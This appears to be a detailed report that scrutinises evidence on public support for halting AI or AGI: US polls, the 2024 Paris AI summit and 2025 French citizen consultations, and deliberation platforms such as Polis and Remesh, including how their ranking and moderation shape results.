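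Even that last result depended heavily on how the pollster asked. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked Americans a similar question, and only 9% expected AI to do more good than harm. Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and offered fewer answer options between good and harm. No rewording of the pause question changed the result by anywhere near 39 points. At least in early 2023, many people's idea of AI in general evidently depended on the description they were given, which is a problem for any question about stopping all AI.

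Still, people were not answering at random. In the Rethink Priorities poll, people who expected harm from AI or worried about it were more likely to support a pause, and those who expected good were more likely to oppose one. YouGov found that frequent users of AI tools were much less likely than other people to be unsure about the pause, and at least as likely to support it. If support came mainly from people with no real opinion, it should have been lower among frequent users.

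### What respondents can choose instead

Changing the alternative offered to respondents had a far larger effect than any of these changes in wording. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely US voters and offered them three policies, two at a time (full questions in *AI Toplines*, 2026). Under "no regulation", the law would hold only the users of AI responsible for illegal acts. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build in safety measures against extreme risks. Under the "ban", building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until research proved them safe, so it was a pause.

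| Choice offered | Ban | Guardrails | No regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | not offered | 17% |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | not offered |
| Guardrails or no regulation | not offered | 78% | 8% |

Support for the ban fell by 42 points when guardrails were also an option, even though the ban was described in almost the same way both times. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets support for the ban as more a rejection of unregulated AI than a call for prohibition. The gap between Verasight's and Quinnipiac's results on a halt probably has much the same cause.

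But the institute campaigns for guardrails and describes them generously, as preventing AI "from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control", without mentioning any drawback or chance of failure. Voters who doubt that such guardrails can be built have no way to say so. The institute says that it mostly paired each option with its strongest objection, but none of these three questions includes an objection. If the alternative were a more realistic form of regulation, support for a halt would probably be between 21% and 63%.

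Voters were less easily swayed on local data centres. A majority (57%) preferred having no data centres to having them without AI rules, and 38% still preferred none when the data centres came with guardrails. Some of this opposition may have little to do with AI safety.

In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they have shown that they can control it. At least 48% of voters must therefore both accept this condition and prefer guardrails to the ban. These views are compatible because a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans, and a voter may want to halt smarter-than-human AI but only regulate AI that is more powerful than today's. This is the closest the survey comes to comparing support for halting different kinds of AI, but the comparison is poor because voters were asked whether they agreed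 with a single statement in one question and had to choose between guardrails and the ban in the other.

The 82% might also have been lower if voters had heard counterarguments. All three statements about controlling AI that the institute presented without them got more than 80%. When it included critics' arguments, support for safety tests and reviews ranged from 59% to 71%. Only 55% supported working with other countries on shared safety standards, after reading that adversaries like China might continue "without restrictions". The proposals differ, so these gaps don't measure the effect of mentioning costs or rivals, but support was lower in each case where the institute included counterarguments.

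Support also tends to fall as the proposed measure gets tougher. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports the American public's responses to statements about AI that has its own experiences, roughly what AIMS calls sentient AI. On a scale centered on zero, the average response was 0.37 to the view that developers should actively avoid building it, 0.20 to the view that they should never build it, and −0.13 to a government ban. AIMS, however, found clear majority support for such a ban. The surveys used different terms and samples, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on any single figure for banning a kind of AI that most people have never had to think about.

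Conjoint experiments can separate these influences. Respondents choose between pairs of proposals whose features vary at random, which lets researchers estimate the effect of each feature. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes such an experiment on AI rules in areas such as work, policing and warfare. Respondents first read about benefits and risks at similar length, then compared proposals that differed in objective, mode and whether they were national or international. The experiment did not vary the kind of AI to be halted. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied that, the definition of AGI, or the mention of rival countries in a question about a halt.

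### The comparison with factory farming

Critics of these polls argue that people will agree to a ban in general terms without supporting any specific policy to achieve it. They cite factory farming, which almost half of US adults have told pollsters they support banning, though most still eat its products. The Sentience Institute, which runs AIMS, also surveyed Americans about animal farming, and a replication found much lower support for a ban, close to 15%.

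One of those researchers nevertheless expected less exaggeration in polls on pausing AI, for two reasons. Unlike a pause on AI, a ban on factory farming would take away something most respondents enjoy. Many people also feel they ought to oppose factory farming, whereas there is no such pressure about AI.

The first reason holds much better for AGI than for AI in general. Halting all AI could take away people's chatbots, translation apps and spam filters, while halting AGI would take away nothing they knowingly use today. If the comparison with farming is sound, polls should overstate support for stopping all AI more than support for stopping AGI.

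A little evidence supports the second reason. Rethink Priorities asked respondents what share of Americans they thought considered extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely, on the theory that people describe others' views more candidly than their own. The average guess was 18%, while 9% held that view themselves. If people were exaggerating their fears to seem responsible, the opposite pattern would be more likely. But the question was about extinction, and nobody seems to have run the same check on support for a halt.

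Other defenders of the polls point to their consistency. One gives little weight to the exact numbers in any single poll, but doubts that a pollster could get the opposite result by rewording the questions. This is a fair point about the public's general caution. For instance, acquiescence can't explain why voters preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, because they had to choose between two options. The argument is weaker for halts, because polls that share a flaw will produce similar results, and most polls that found large majorities for a halt didn't offer regulation as an alternative.

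There is also at least one exception, an informal survey of 1,484 Americans on Prolific in which more people opposed a pause on further AI development than supported it. Prolific's users may be less worried about AI than other Americans, but Rethink Priorities found two-to-one support for a pause on the same website when it asked about only certain kinds of AI research. The pause on AI development may have lacked majority support because it was broader, but this is only a guess because the two surveys were separate and asked different questions.

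## The 2024 Paris summit consultation and its votes on citizens' proposals

In autumn 2024, members of the public could write their own proposals about AI in an open consultation, whereas in polls, pollsters write the proposals. The consultation was held ahead of the AI Action Summit, an international meeting that France hosted in Paris in February 2025. Some participants proposed stopping all use of AI, and others voted on the idea. The published results include no proposal about AGI or superintelligence.

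### How the consultation worked

Five organisations ran the consultation in partnership with the French presidency. Their joint account, *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*, lists them as Make.org, which runs online consultations; The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit; the university Sciences Po; the AI & Society Institute at the École normale supérieure; and the Conseil national du numérique, France's digital council. Supporters included the insurer AXA and the consultancy Capgemini Invent.

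Participants answered one question, "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?" They could submit short proposals and vote on other people's, choosing for, against or neutral. The organisers' report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), counts 11,661 participants and 121,325 votes between 16 September and 4 November. Participants submitted 575 proposals, of which the organisers validated 502. Make.org's results page of the same name gives the same numbers of participants and votes but lists 649 proposals, without explaining the difference.

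These totals average out to about 10 votes per participant and 240 per validated proposal. The average participant therefore voted on about 2% of the proposals, and mostly different people voted on each one. Even if the voters on each proposal had been a random sample of all participants, a percentage based on 240 votes would have a margin of error of about six points.

### The sorting rule

The organisers sorted the validated proposals into four groups by their votes. They then applied a stricter test to the popular and controversial groups to remove borderline cases.

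| Group | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Popular | More than 60% in favour | More than 63% in favour |
| Controversial | Fewer than 60% in favour and more than 15% against | Fewer than 55% in favour and more than 20% against |
| Rejected | More than 60% against | None |
| Low-frequency | More than 40% neutral | None |

The name "low-frequency" is confusing because the test is about neutral votes, not how often anyone made or saw the proposal. A later French report by Make.org and other partners uses a better name for the same group, "peu engageantes" (not very engaging). The tests also overlap. A proposal with 65% against it meets both the first test for "controversial" and the test for "rejected", so the organisers must have given rejection priority.

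In the last step, the organisers read the remaining proposals and grouped similar ones into "ideas". An idea counted as controversial if it contained more than two controversial proposals. According to the report, a popular idea needed more than five popular proposals, although two of the ideas on its list have exactly five. This produced 15 popular ideas and 9 controversial ones.

These five proposals all appear on Make.org's list of the most controversial, but their results vary widely. The neutral share is calculated as the remainder.

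| Proposal | In favour | Against | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support retraining to prepare workers for AI | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| "We need to stop using AI" | 49% | 39% | 12% |
| "AI should be banned outright" | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| Use AI to simplify all administrative procedures | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| Introduce AI management tools in hospitals to save money | 28% | 59% | 13% |

Retraining had nearly twice as many supporters as opponents, while the hospital proposal was two points short of outright rejection. The label therefore shows only that a proposal lacked broad support and met substantial opposition, not which side was larger.

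### The proposals to stop AI

One participant wrote "We need to stop using AI", citing the "perverse uses to which it is put". The vote was 49% in favour, 39% against and 12% neutral. The proposal fell short of the 60% in favour needed to be popular, and it had too few votes against to be rejected and far too few neutral votes to be low-frequency. It counted as controversial under both tests. The first required less than 60% in favour and more than 15% against, and the second required less than 55% in favour and more than 20% against.

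The proposal "AI should be banned outright" was handled the same way, with 44% in favour, 38% against and 18% neutral. Its author called AI "an absolute nuisance" that destroys jobs and creates misery.

More people voted for each proposal than against it, by ten points for the first and six for the second. Among voters who took a side, 56% supported the first and 54% the second. But if each proposal got about the average number of votes, these leads could be due to chance in who took part.

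The organisers grouped 14 such proposals into the controversial idea "Stop the use of AI", which they describe as a call for a complete ban on use from people who see AI as a danger or a nuisance. This idea concerns use, whereas most campaigns want to halt development. The second proposal could cover both, since a technology that is "banned outright" presumably can't be developed either, but its author didn't say so. Neither proposal includes an end date or a condition for allowing AI again, so both are bans in the strict sense.

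No major campaign says it wants to stop all AI, but these proposals show that some members of the public do. They wrote 14 of the 502 proposals, or just under 3%, while 56 proposals were about using AI to make administrative procedures easier. The number of proposals is a poor guide to support, though, because it depends on how many people took the trouble to write. When participants voted, the proposal to simplify all administrative procedures with AI did slightly worse than either of the two proposals to stop AI.

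Few voters chose the neutral option on stopping AI, which suggests that most had an opinion, but it is less clear what that opinion was about. Both proposals combine a complaint with a remedy. Someone angry about AI destroying jobs could vote for the second proposal without considering that stopping AI would also mean giving up tools such as translation apps.

The 49% support for stopping all use of AI is well above the 30% who chose to stop powerful AI in Quinnipiac's poll, although stopping all use is far more drastic. But consultation participants voted on each proposal separately, so they could support both a ban and something milder, while Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose one option. The consultation participants also lived in a different country and had volunteered to take part.

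### More support for monitoring and limits

The idea "Monitor the expansion of AI and better define its role in society" had 86% agreement on Make.org's results page. It combines 34 proposals, the most of any popular idea, and includes keeping AI under human control to prevent "potential loss of control". One slogan quoted in the report was "control AI before it controls us". Many supporters of a halt on AGI share this fear, but these participants wanted oversight.

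The 86% may be higher than average agreement with the 34 proposals. For the later French consultation, Make.org published both a headline percentage for each popular idea and the average vote on its proposals. For the main governance ideas, the headline percentage was three to nine points higher than the average. If the same was true in 2024, average agreement with monitoring was between 77% and 83%, still far above the votes for stopping AI.

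Another popular idea, put forward in 27 proposals, was to limit AI to specific uses and sectors. These proposals would restrict AI in areas such as education, recruitment and weapons, while participants were more willing to accept it in medical research. Some wanted society to decide, after public debate, where AI development should speed up and where it should not. A total ban on AI in schools or hiring is a halt limited to one sector, so participants did not oppose halts in principle, but they were divided over halting all AI.

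The popular idea "Limit the environmental impact of AI" combines ten proposals, one of which the organisers list as "Halting the development of AI if it becomes too harmful". If the organisers kept to their rule that every proposal in a popular idea had more than 63% in favour, support for this conditional halt would be at least 14 points higher than for an immediate end to the use of AI. But the proposal was about environmental damage, and its condition is so vague that a voter who thinks AI is harmless could agree to it. The report gives neither the proposal's full wording nor its votes.

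Axel Dauchez, the founder of Make.org, summed up the results at a public meeting in Paris in February 2025. According to Conseil national du numérique's *IA : la voie citoyenne*, he said that participants were fairly open to AI but wanted very active vigilance over how it is applied, and that most wanted AI to inform human decisions and never replace them. He also called them fairly favourable to AI in public services. That is a generous reading, because the popular idea of introducing AI gradually in public services rested on 5 proposals, while 70 proposals for using AI to streamline administration or ease its procedures were grouped under controversial ideas. Eight of the nine controversial ideas involve using AI more or adapting to it, and the ninth is to stop using it.

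### The missing proposal on AGI

None of the 24 ideas is about AGI, superintelligence or a pause in training more powerful models. Someone may still have proposed a halt, because the 24 ideas cover 360 proposals and the report doesn't describe the other 142. A popular idea needed about five similar proposals, so a halt on AGI that only two or three people proposed would not have qualified, however many people voted for it.

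The consultation therefore can't show whether participants would have preferred halting AGI to halting all AI, or how many would have supported either if offered both. The absence of AGI also doesn't indicate that participants opposed halting it. The organisers had asked for ideas on serving the public good, and most people's ideas concerned schools, jobs, hospitals and paperwork. At most, the result suggests that AGI was not the main thing on these participants' minds in 2024.

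The organisers' recommendations to the summit come closer to the subject, but they draw on a second consultation, of experts. The Future Society led it and collected views from more than 200 people in universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents. The organisers then merged the results of both consultations into five priorities:

- global governance of AI that includes civil society and poorer countries
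- shared standards for safe AI
- education and training
- environmental sustainability
- AI for the public interest

The second priority includes "clear thresholds for AI oversight". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site about a discussion at the summit, describes thresholds as points fixed in advance, above which "additional mitigations are deemed necessary". A mitigation could be a pause in development, more testing or tighter security. Neither of the organisers' two summaries mentions a pause or gives a percentage of citizens in favour of thresholds at which development would stop.

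The thresholds probably came from the experts. Neither the thresholds nor the "AI Corporation Commitments Report Card" that accompanies them in the recommendations is among the citizens' 24 ideas. At least some of the experts had a say in the details. OpenMined's *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit* explains that the organisation contributed expertise on auditing and transparency to the final report. The organisers present the five priorities as the outcome of a process with more than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts, so readers could easily credit the citizens with proposals they never voted on.

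### The French consultation of 2025

Make.org ran a similar consultation about AI in France from June to October 2025, asking "Comment l'IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques ?" (How can AI improve the lives of the French while limiting the risks?). *Dialogue national IA* (2025), the report on its results, uses the same four groups but a stricter second test. Popular proposals needed at least 70% in favour, and both popular and controversial proposals needed at least 100 votes.

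| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11,661 | 33,922 |
| Proposals submitted | 575 | 1,025 |
| Proposals validated | 502 | 953 |
| Votes | 121,325 | 102,236 |
| Votes per participant | about 10 | about 3 |
| Votes per validated proposal | about 240 | about 107 |
| Popular ideas | 15 | 12 |
| Controversial ideas | 9 | 4 |

Nearly three times as many people took part as in 2024, but they cast fewer votes, so the results for individual proposals were no more precise. A percentage based on 107 votes has a margin of error of more than nine points.

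One of the four controversial ideas was to strictly limit or ban the use of AI. Its 16 proposals averaged 45% in favour, 38% against and 17% neutral, nearly the same result as for "AI should be banned outright" a year earlier. Each proposal needed 100 votes, so the average includes at least 1,600 votes and the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

The 45% does not measure support for a ban alone, because the idea also includes proposals to keep AI out of certain settings, such as education and social media, or to allow it only where it is essential. Two proposals that seem to belong to it appear on Make.org's results page for the consultation, *Comment l'IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques ?*. One would bar minors from using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and had 45% in favour and 38% against. The other would require a permit to use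 AI, reserved for researchers and doctors, and had 29% in favour and 56% against. The permit would in effect ban AI for most people, yet it was much less popular than the outright ban had been in 2024. Perhaps voters disliked the privilege for professionals more than the restriction.

Limiting AI was a popular idea in 2024 and part of a controversial one in 2025, but this doesn't show that opinion had changed. The organisers grouped limits with bans only in 2025, and participants had written different proposals each year. A limit on AI in weapons or recruitment may well appeal to people who see no reason to stop 17-year-olds from using chatbots.

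Another proposal from 2025 resembles the conditional halts that campaigns demand. It would create a government body to measure risks and safety locks and to prevent the use of any risky AI. Of those who voted on it, 48% were in favour, 23% were against and 29% were neutral. Opposition was much lower than to the bans, but support was about the same, and many more voters were neutral. The technical wording may have put some of them off.

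None of the 16 popular and controversial ideas in the 2025 report is about AGI, superintelligence or a pause in development, and the 2024 report had none either. The 16 ideas cover only 268 of the 953 validated proposals, so their content is even weaker evidence than in 2024 that nobody raised the subject. The closest popular idea was to keep humans in control and making the decisions, with an average of 78% in favour across 25 proposals.

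### Volunteers and a hopeful question

Participants in both consultations had selected themselves. The organisers compared the voters with the French population but didn't publish results weighted to match it.

In 2024, people aged 55 and over cast 53% of the votes but make up 42% of the population, while those aged 25 to 44 cast 18% and make up 29%. If older people in France are more willing than younger people to halt AI, as older Americans were in the Future of Life Institute's survey, their overrepresentation raised support for halting it.

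The 2025 voters differed from those of 2024. People aged 55 and over cast 40% of the votes, slightly less than their share of the population, and the regional spread was close to the population's. Men cast 57% of the votes, up from 50%. Votes on bans and strict limits were still similar to those of 2024, which is modest evidence that age didn't produce the earlier result. The comparison is rough because the proposals differed, and it can't rule out a bias common to both groups, since all the voters chose to take part.

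The direction of such a bias is hard to guess. People who hate AI have a strong reason to vote for banning it, but they may also be the least likely to visit a website that invites ideas for making AI useful. There is no visible sign that a campaign for a halt mobilised its supporters in either year. PauseAI's members, for example, would presumably have proposed a pause on training the largest models, but the published ideas include no such proposal. A sponsor may have taken part, however. Someone using the name Axa proposed training people to use AI in their jobs, and the proposal got 45% in favour and 38% against.

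Both questions assume that AI will stay. Anyone who wanted to stop it had to reject that premise to answer, and some may have decided that their view was unwelcome. The organisations behind the 2025 consultation, which include the postal service La Poste, the computer science institute Inria and the technology fair Viva Technology, had good reason to ask how AI could improve lives. The framing probably reduced the number of proposals for a halt. Its effect on the votes is less obvious, since people who saw "AI should be banned outright" could vote for it regardless of the original question. The 2025 question mentioned risks, but proposals to limit or ban AI were no more common, at 16 out of 953.

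The organisers also gave participants no balanced briefing and no opportunity to discuss the proposals. The 2024 report contains several essays on the benefits and risks of AI, but it came out on 21 November, after voting had ended. Participants voted on single-sentence proposals that they could not amend.

The proposals to develop AI for health diagnostics each had more than 63% in favour, while 49% supported ending the use of AI. If the same people had voted on both, at least 12% would have supported two proposals that can't both be carried out. In a discussion, someone would probably have pointed out the conflict, and the ban's author might have added an exception for hospitals. The vote didn't allow this, so nobody knows how many of the 49% would have preferred a ban with exceptions.

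### What the summit did with the results

The organisers promised to submit the results to the summit's working groups. In December 2024 they presented the results to more than 100 leaders from government, industry and civil society at the Athens Roundtable, an AI governance conference held at the OECD in Paris. Anne Bouverot, the French president's special envoy for the summit, thanked the participants and said she was glad that they were "calling us to action", but she did not commit to adopting any of their ideas.

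The summit's final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, refers to actions "to advance the public interest and to bridge digital divides". The consultation's question also emphasised the public interest, but the French government had chosen that theme before anyone voted. The organisers had recommended a "GreenAI Leaderboard" and a task force on disruption to jobs, and the summit launched something similar to each, an AI Energy Score Leaderboard and observatories of AI's effects on work. The organisers do not claim in any of their accounts that the consultation led to either.

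Participants had shown far more enthusiasm for monitoring AI than for spreading it, and the summit disappointed many observers on this point. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, criticises the summit for turning to "boosterism" when it should have faced the prospect of AGI. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* says leaders preferred to talk about accelerating progress, and reports that the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the statement. Komaitis (2025), in *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts*, argues that such summits need a new way of involving people outside government.

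The strongest demand for a halt in this process came after the citizens had finished voting. On 11 February 2025, at a side event where the organisers presented the results, 61 participants proposed measures to fill gaps in AI governance. According to *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025), The Future Society and the think tank Renaissance Numérique reduced these to ten and asked civil society organisations to rank them. The 44 that replied ranked legally binding "red lines" prohibiting "certain high-risk or uncontrollable AI systems" first, followed by independent audits.

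A ban on uncontrollable systems could well cover superintelligence, though the measure doesn't name it. The organisations' support was broad but weaker than the "overwhelming consensus" that Jeanmaire and colleagues describe. Each organisation gave ten points to its first choice, nine to its second and so on. The red lines averaged 7.25, about the score they would have received if every organisation had ranked them third or fourth.

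Jeanmaire and colleagues present the ranking as building on the views of more than 11,000 citizens. The citizens had asked for monitoring, limits on particular uses and international rules, which are all compatible with red lines. But 44 organisations that had volunteered to answer a survey made the choice to prohibit uncontrollable systems and to rank that first.

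## Statement-voting and collective dialogues on Polis and Remesh

Make.org's organisers counted all votes together, so a proposal only needed enough support overall. Polis and Remesh also check whether a statement has support in every group of participants, so a halt that most people favour can rank below milder proposals. Organisers have used both platforms for discussions of AI since 2023, but none appears to have published a result on halting AGI, superintelligence or all AI. The closest result is from March 2026, when a few dozen people at a conference in Oxford voted on slowing AI down.

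### How Polis ranks statements

Polis records each vote as +1 (agree), −1 (disagree) or 0 (pass). Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, a paper by the platform's developers, explain how the software groups participants by their votes. If a participant hasn't voted on a statement, the software fills in the average vote on that statement. It then places people who voted alike close together on a map and divides the map into two to five groups. It leaves out anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements. The grouping doesn't use participants' age or party.

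For each group, the software estimates the probability *P* that a member agrees with a statement:

*P* = (1 + number who agreed) / (2 + number who voted)

The added 1 and 2 matter only when few people have voted. If a group's only three voters all agree, *P* is 4/5 instead of 1, and if nobody has voted, it is 1/2. The software then multiplies all the groups' values of *P* together. Small and colleagues call the result "group-aware consensus" and intend it to protect minorities from being outvoted.

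The table applies the formula to groups of 773 and 273 people, the sizes in a study of Americans described below. It assumes everyone votes, so *P* is nearly equal to the share who agree.

| Agree, group of 773 | Agree, group of 273 | Agree overall | Consensus score | Lowest agreement in either group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 77% | 0.36 | 40% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 | 70% |
| 90% | 60% | 82% | 0.54 | 60% |

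A statement with support from 90% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller group scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. It ranks below a statement with 70% support in each group, which scores 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, even though 77% of all participants agree with the first and only 70% with the second. If everyone in the larger group wanted a halt and nobody in the smaller group did, the halt would have 74% support but a score of almost zero.

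Poll majorities for a pause therefore don't reliably predict how it would score on Polis. A pause with 67% support, as in Verasight's poll, would score 0.45 if both groups backed it equally and close to zero if all its supporters belonged to the larger group.

The score also depends on how many groups there are. A statement with 70% support in every group scores 0.49 if there are two groups and 0.34 if there are three. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations and recalculated the number of groups from the final votes for 112 of them. The recalculated number differed from the one Polis had reported in 42 conversations, and was higher in 33 of those. Gelauff does not argue that the recalculated groups are better. But Polis starts each calculation from its previous grouping, so the groups it reports depend partly on the order in which votes arrived, as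 do the scores of statements on which the groups disagree.

### How Remesh estimates everyone's agreement

On Remesh, participants answer an open question in their own words, then vote on some of the other answers and choose between pairs of them. Konya, Schirch and colleagues used the platform to write guidelines for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccines and wars (*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, 2023). For each topic, more than 1,500 Americans wrote about 5,000 responses and cast nearly 100,000 votes. Each response got about 20 votes on average, in dialogues that usually had hundreds of participants.

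Remesh estimates the missing votes in a step called elicitation inference, in which a model learns from the actual votes roughly which opinions go together. If Ann and Ben have agreed on everything they both voted on, and Ben supported a response that Ann never saw, the model will probably count Ann as a supporter too. Remesh's percentages include these predictions. Polis also fills in missing votes, but only to draw its map, and it calculates its consensus score from actual votes.

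Such predictions are least reliable for people with unusual combinations of opinions. Someone who loves chatbots but wants to halt AGI may seem, from her other votes, to oppose any halt. There may be many such people, since AIMS respondents who came across AI more often were less willing to slow it but no less willing to ban advanced forms of it.

Konya and colleagues also used a different ranking rule from Polis. They ranked each response by its lowest agreement in any group (the last column of the table above), according to the appendix to *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*. This rule places a response with 70% agreement in both groups above one with 90% in one group and 60% in the other, while the Polis formula reverses that order. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) describes both platforms as using "bridging-based ranking", which rewards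 approval in all groups, but their rankings can still differ on which of two proposals has more common ground.

The finished guidelines had 75 to 81% support. They covered how AI assistants should behave, so the result provides no evidence on whether Americans want to halt AI development.

### The search for votes on a halt

The most likely place to find such a vote is a Polis conversation prompted by the pause letter of March 2023. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that organises public input on AI, opened the conversation on its website soon after the letter appeared. The introduction, *Mapping the AI Hyperspace*, invited anyone to vote and add statements. The organisers wanted to find out where people agreed and disagreed, and to use the answers to plan a series of public consultations. They warned that the exercise "is not intended to be, and cannot be, fully representative".

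They also promised to release a report and the data once the conversation closed, but don't appear to have done so. *Alignment Assemblies*, the project's list of its 2023 consultations, includes five others but not this one. Readers therefore can't tell from published results whether participants supported the six-month pause or whether anyone proposed a longer one.

*Polis 2.0*, by Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill, reports a much larger Polis study with a better sample. The study recruited over 1,000 Americans, using quotas to match the population on traits such as gender, region and income, though Democrats were slightly overrepresented and people aged 18 to 24 slightly underrepresented. The organisers wrote about 150 initial statements, and participants added about 1,000 more. Participants cast an average of 77 votes each, 87,317 in total, so a typical participant saw only about 7% of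 the statements.

Polis divided the participants into two groups. The larger, with 773 people, had more Democrats and independents and was very interested in regulating AI. The smaller, with 273, had more Republicans, was more optimistic about AI and worried somewhat more about government overreach. Both groups agreed that AI needs regulation to prevent misuse, protect privacy and keep its development ethical. A consensus statement on jobs, compiled from participants' contributions, begins with agreement that AI "is the future of technological advances".

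The presentation has a slide titled "Conflict & Existential Risk", so the subject presumably came up, but it isn't among the five topics that participants considered most important (privacy, regulation, deepfakes, jobs and education). Kroner Dale and colleagues do not appear to have published votes on any statement about stopping AI or AGI. Any such figures would be rough for the smaller group, because each statement received about 76 votes on average, perhaps 20 of them from that group, and a percentage based on 20 votes has a margin of error of about 22 points.

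The Collective Intelligence Project has since run a recurring international exercise called Global Dialogues, in which participants answer questions and vote on one another's ideas. *Global Dialogues* describes the exercise as a way to build an open dataset of how views on AI change. The ninth round, about AI in democracy, had 1,103 participants from 69 countries. The project recruited them through Prolific, and 67% were under 35. It calls the round "not a nationally representative opinion poll".

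The published summary of that round includes no question about pausing AI or AGI, although earlier rounds may have asked one. Most participants did support permanent limits on some uses, with 71% saying AI should never set a criminal sentence and 66% saying it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it made more accurate decisions than people. Half wanted AI to help them understand community issues but wanted to make the decisions themselves. Many participants in the French consultations also wanted to keep AI out of some roles and use it in others.

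### The Oxford vote on slowing down

The conference in Oxford was about AI and community care, and its participants were not a sample of any population. They voted on 20 statements, including one that "we should slow down on AI" until people better understand its effects. This is a proposal for a conditional slowdown of AI in general, not a halt.

Two pages report the results with different figures. The Civic AI Conference's *Community Voices on AI* (2026) is the organisers' report, while *Polis Deliberation Mirror* (2026) uses files exported from the same conversation. The consensus scores in the table are calculated from the rounded percentages, without the small-number adjustment.

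| | Conference report | Exported files |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 61 | 62 |
| Votes on all statements | 551 | 671 |
| Agree with slowing down | 64% | 62% |
| Disagree | 24% | 24% |
| Sizes of the three groups | 17, 21 and 8 | 21, 17 and 7 |
| Agree with slowing down, by group | 31%, 79% and 100% | 50%, 73% and 100% |
| Consensus score | 0.24 | 0.37 |

According to the exported files, only 37 people voted on slowing down, so the 64% is a share of those voters, not of all participants. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 16 points.

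The overall percentages hardly differ between the conference report and the exported files, but the groups do. In the report, nobody in the smallest group agreed with offering imperfect AI tools to families caring for someone seriously ill, while in the exported files everyone in the smallest group who voted on it agreed. The two groups evidently contain different people. The consensus score for slowing down is also 1.5 times as high in one version as in the other. With so few participants, the groups are too unstable to support the labels the organisers gave them, such as "Innovation-Ready" and "Principled Sceptics".

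The organisers listed slowing down under "Where Opinions Differ". Under "What We Agree On", they listed a proposal that the UK create "an independent body with real power to shut down harmful AI systems", which 74% supported and 9% opposed. This body could halt AI systems, but only those judged harmful. Some participants seem to have preferred a regulator that could stop particular systems over a general slowdown.

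The reported contrast between agreement on a regulator and division over a slowdown depends on the ranking rule, and the difference is small. In the exported files, agreement with the regulator was 58%, 80% and 75% in the three groups, which gives a consensus score of 0.35, about the same as the 0.37 for slowing down. If the ranking uses the lowest agreement in any group, the regulator ranks higher, with 58% against 50% for slowing down.

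### Who decides what participants vote on

The organisers probably wrote the statement about slowing down. In the exported files, all 20 statements have the same date and only one participant is marked as a comment author. Organisers commonly write statements, known as seeds, before voting begins. In the conversations Gelauff studied, the median organiser wrote 23.

Seeds usually meet more opposition than participants' own statements. Gelauff found that 29% of votes on seeds were disagreements, compared with 17% on participants' statements. The 24% disagreement in Oxford with slowing down is therefore unremarkable for a seed. Organisers may deliberately include contentious ideas to test opinion, while participants may write what they expect others to accept. If so, a proposal to halt might get more support if it came from a participant than from an organiser, partly because the participant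 would phrase it more agreeably.

Wording can also turn agreement into division. When Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to discuss regulating Uber, the company's supporters and opponents disagreed about whether it was already regulated enough, but both groups agreed on fair regulation and compulsory liability insurance. Small and colleagues point out that several topics with majority support became divisive when participants framed them differently. People who would split over "stop AI" might similarly agree that AI companies should prove their systems safe, even if that proof would take decades.

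Polis is poorly suited to asking about a halt directly. Small and colleagues advise against narrow yes-or-no questions, and cite "Should we ban all guns?" as a leading question. They also say the platform performs less well when organisers want to rank alternatives, which would be a problem when comparing a halt on all AI with a halt on AGI.

AllOurIdeas, a platform that asks participants to choose between pairs of statements, is better for that purpose. The Collective Intelligence Project used it with OpenAI in June 2023 to ask 1,000 Americans, matched to the population on several traits, what mattered most to them in making AI safe. Participants could also submit their own statements. The top-ranked statement was about people understanding AI and not relying on something they don't understand. The lowest-ranked was a call to get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild".

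According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report* (2023), the moderators removed one participant's statement that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL" because they could not act on it. Their decision was understandable, since the project wanted to identify risks for which OpenAI and others could develop tests, but it meant that nobody could vote for stopping all AI. The high rank of oversight and understanding therefore doesn't show that participants preferred them to a complete halt. Under the same rule, the moderators might have kept a proposal to halt AGI, because a company trying to build AGI could decide to stop.

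The project later reported in *Alignment Assemblies* (2023) that its consultations had produced "only a few divisive statements for every few hundred consensus statements". Removing calls to stop AI would tend to make a consultation look more united, but the project doesn't report how many such statements it removed.

About half of the conversations in Gelauff's study used strict moderation, where participants see a new statement only after a moderator approves it. Participants receive no notice when their statements are rejected. In the *Polis 2.0* study, moderators removed 300 comments, and the voting results would not include any calls for a halt among them.

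Some evidence suggests that moderators don't mainly remove contentious ideas. Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements that had already received votes with others from the same conversations. The rejected statements had less agreement, mostly because more people had passed on them. The difference in disagreement was too small to rule out chance. Many of the rejected statements may have been unclear. The comparison can't cover statements that moderators rejected before anyone voted, which include all those rejected under strict moderation.

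Once a statement is approved, Polis usually shows it more often if earlier voters agreed with it than if they rejected it. If all of the first ten voters agreed with one statement and all ten disagreed with another, the formula makes the first 121 times as likely to appear next, provided the two are otherwise equal. The formula also favours statements that separate the groups, which somewhat helps divisive proposals.

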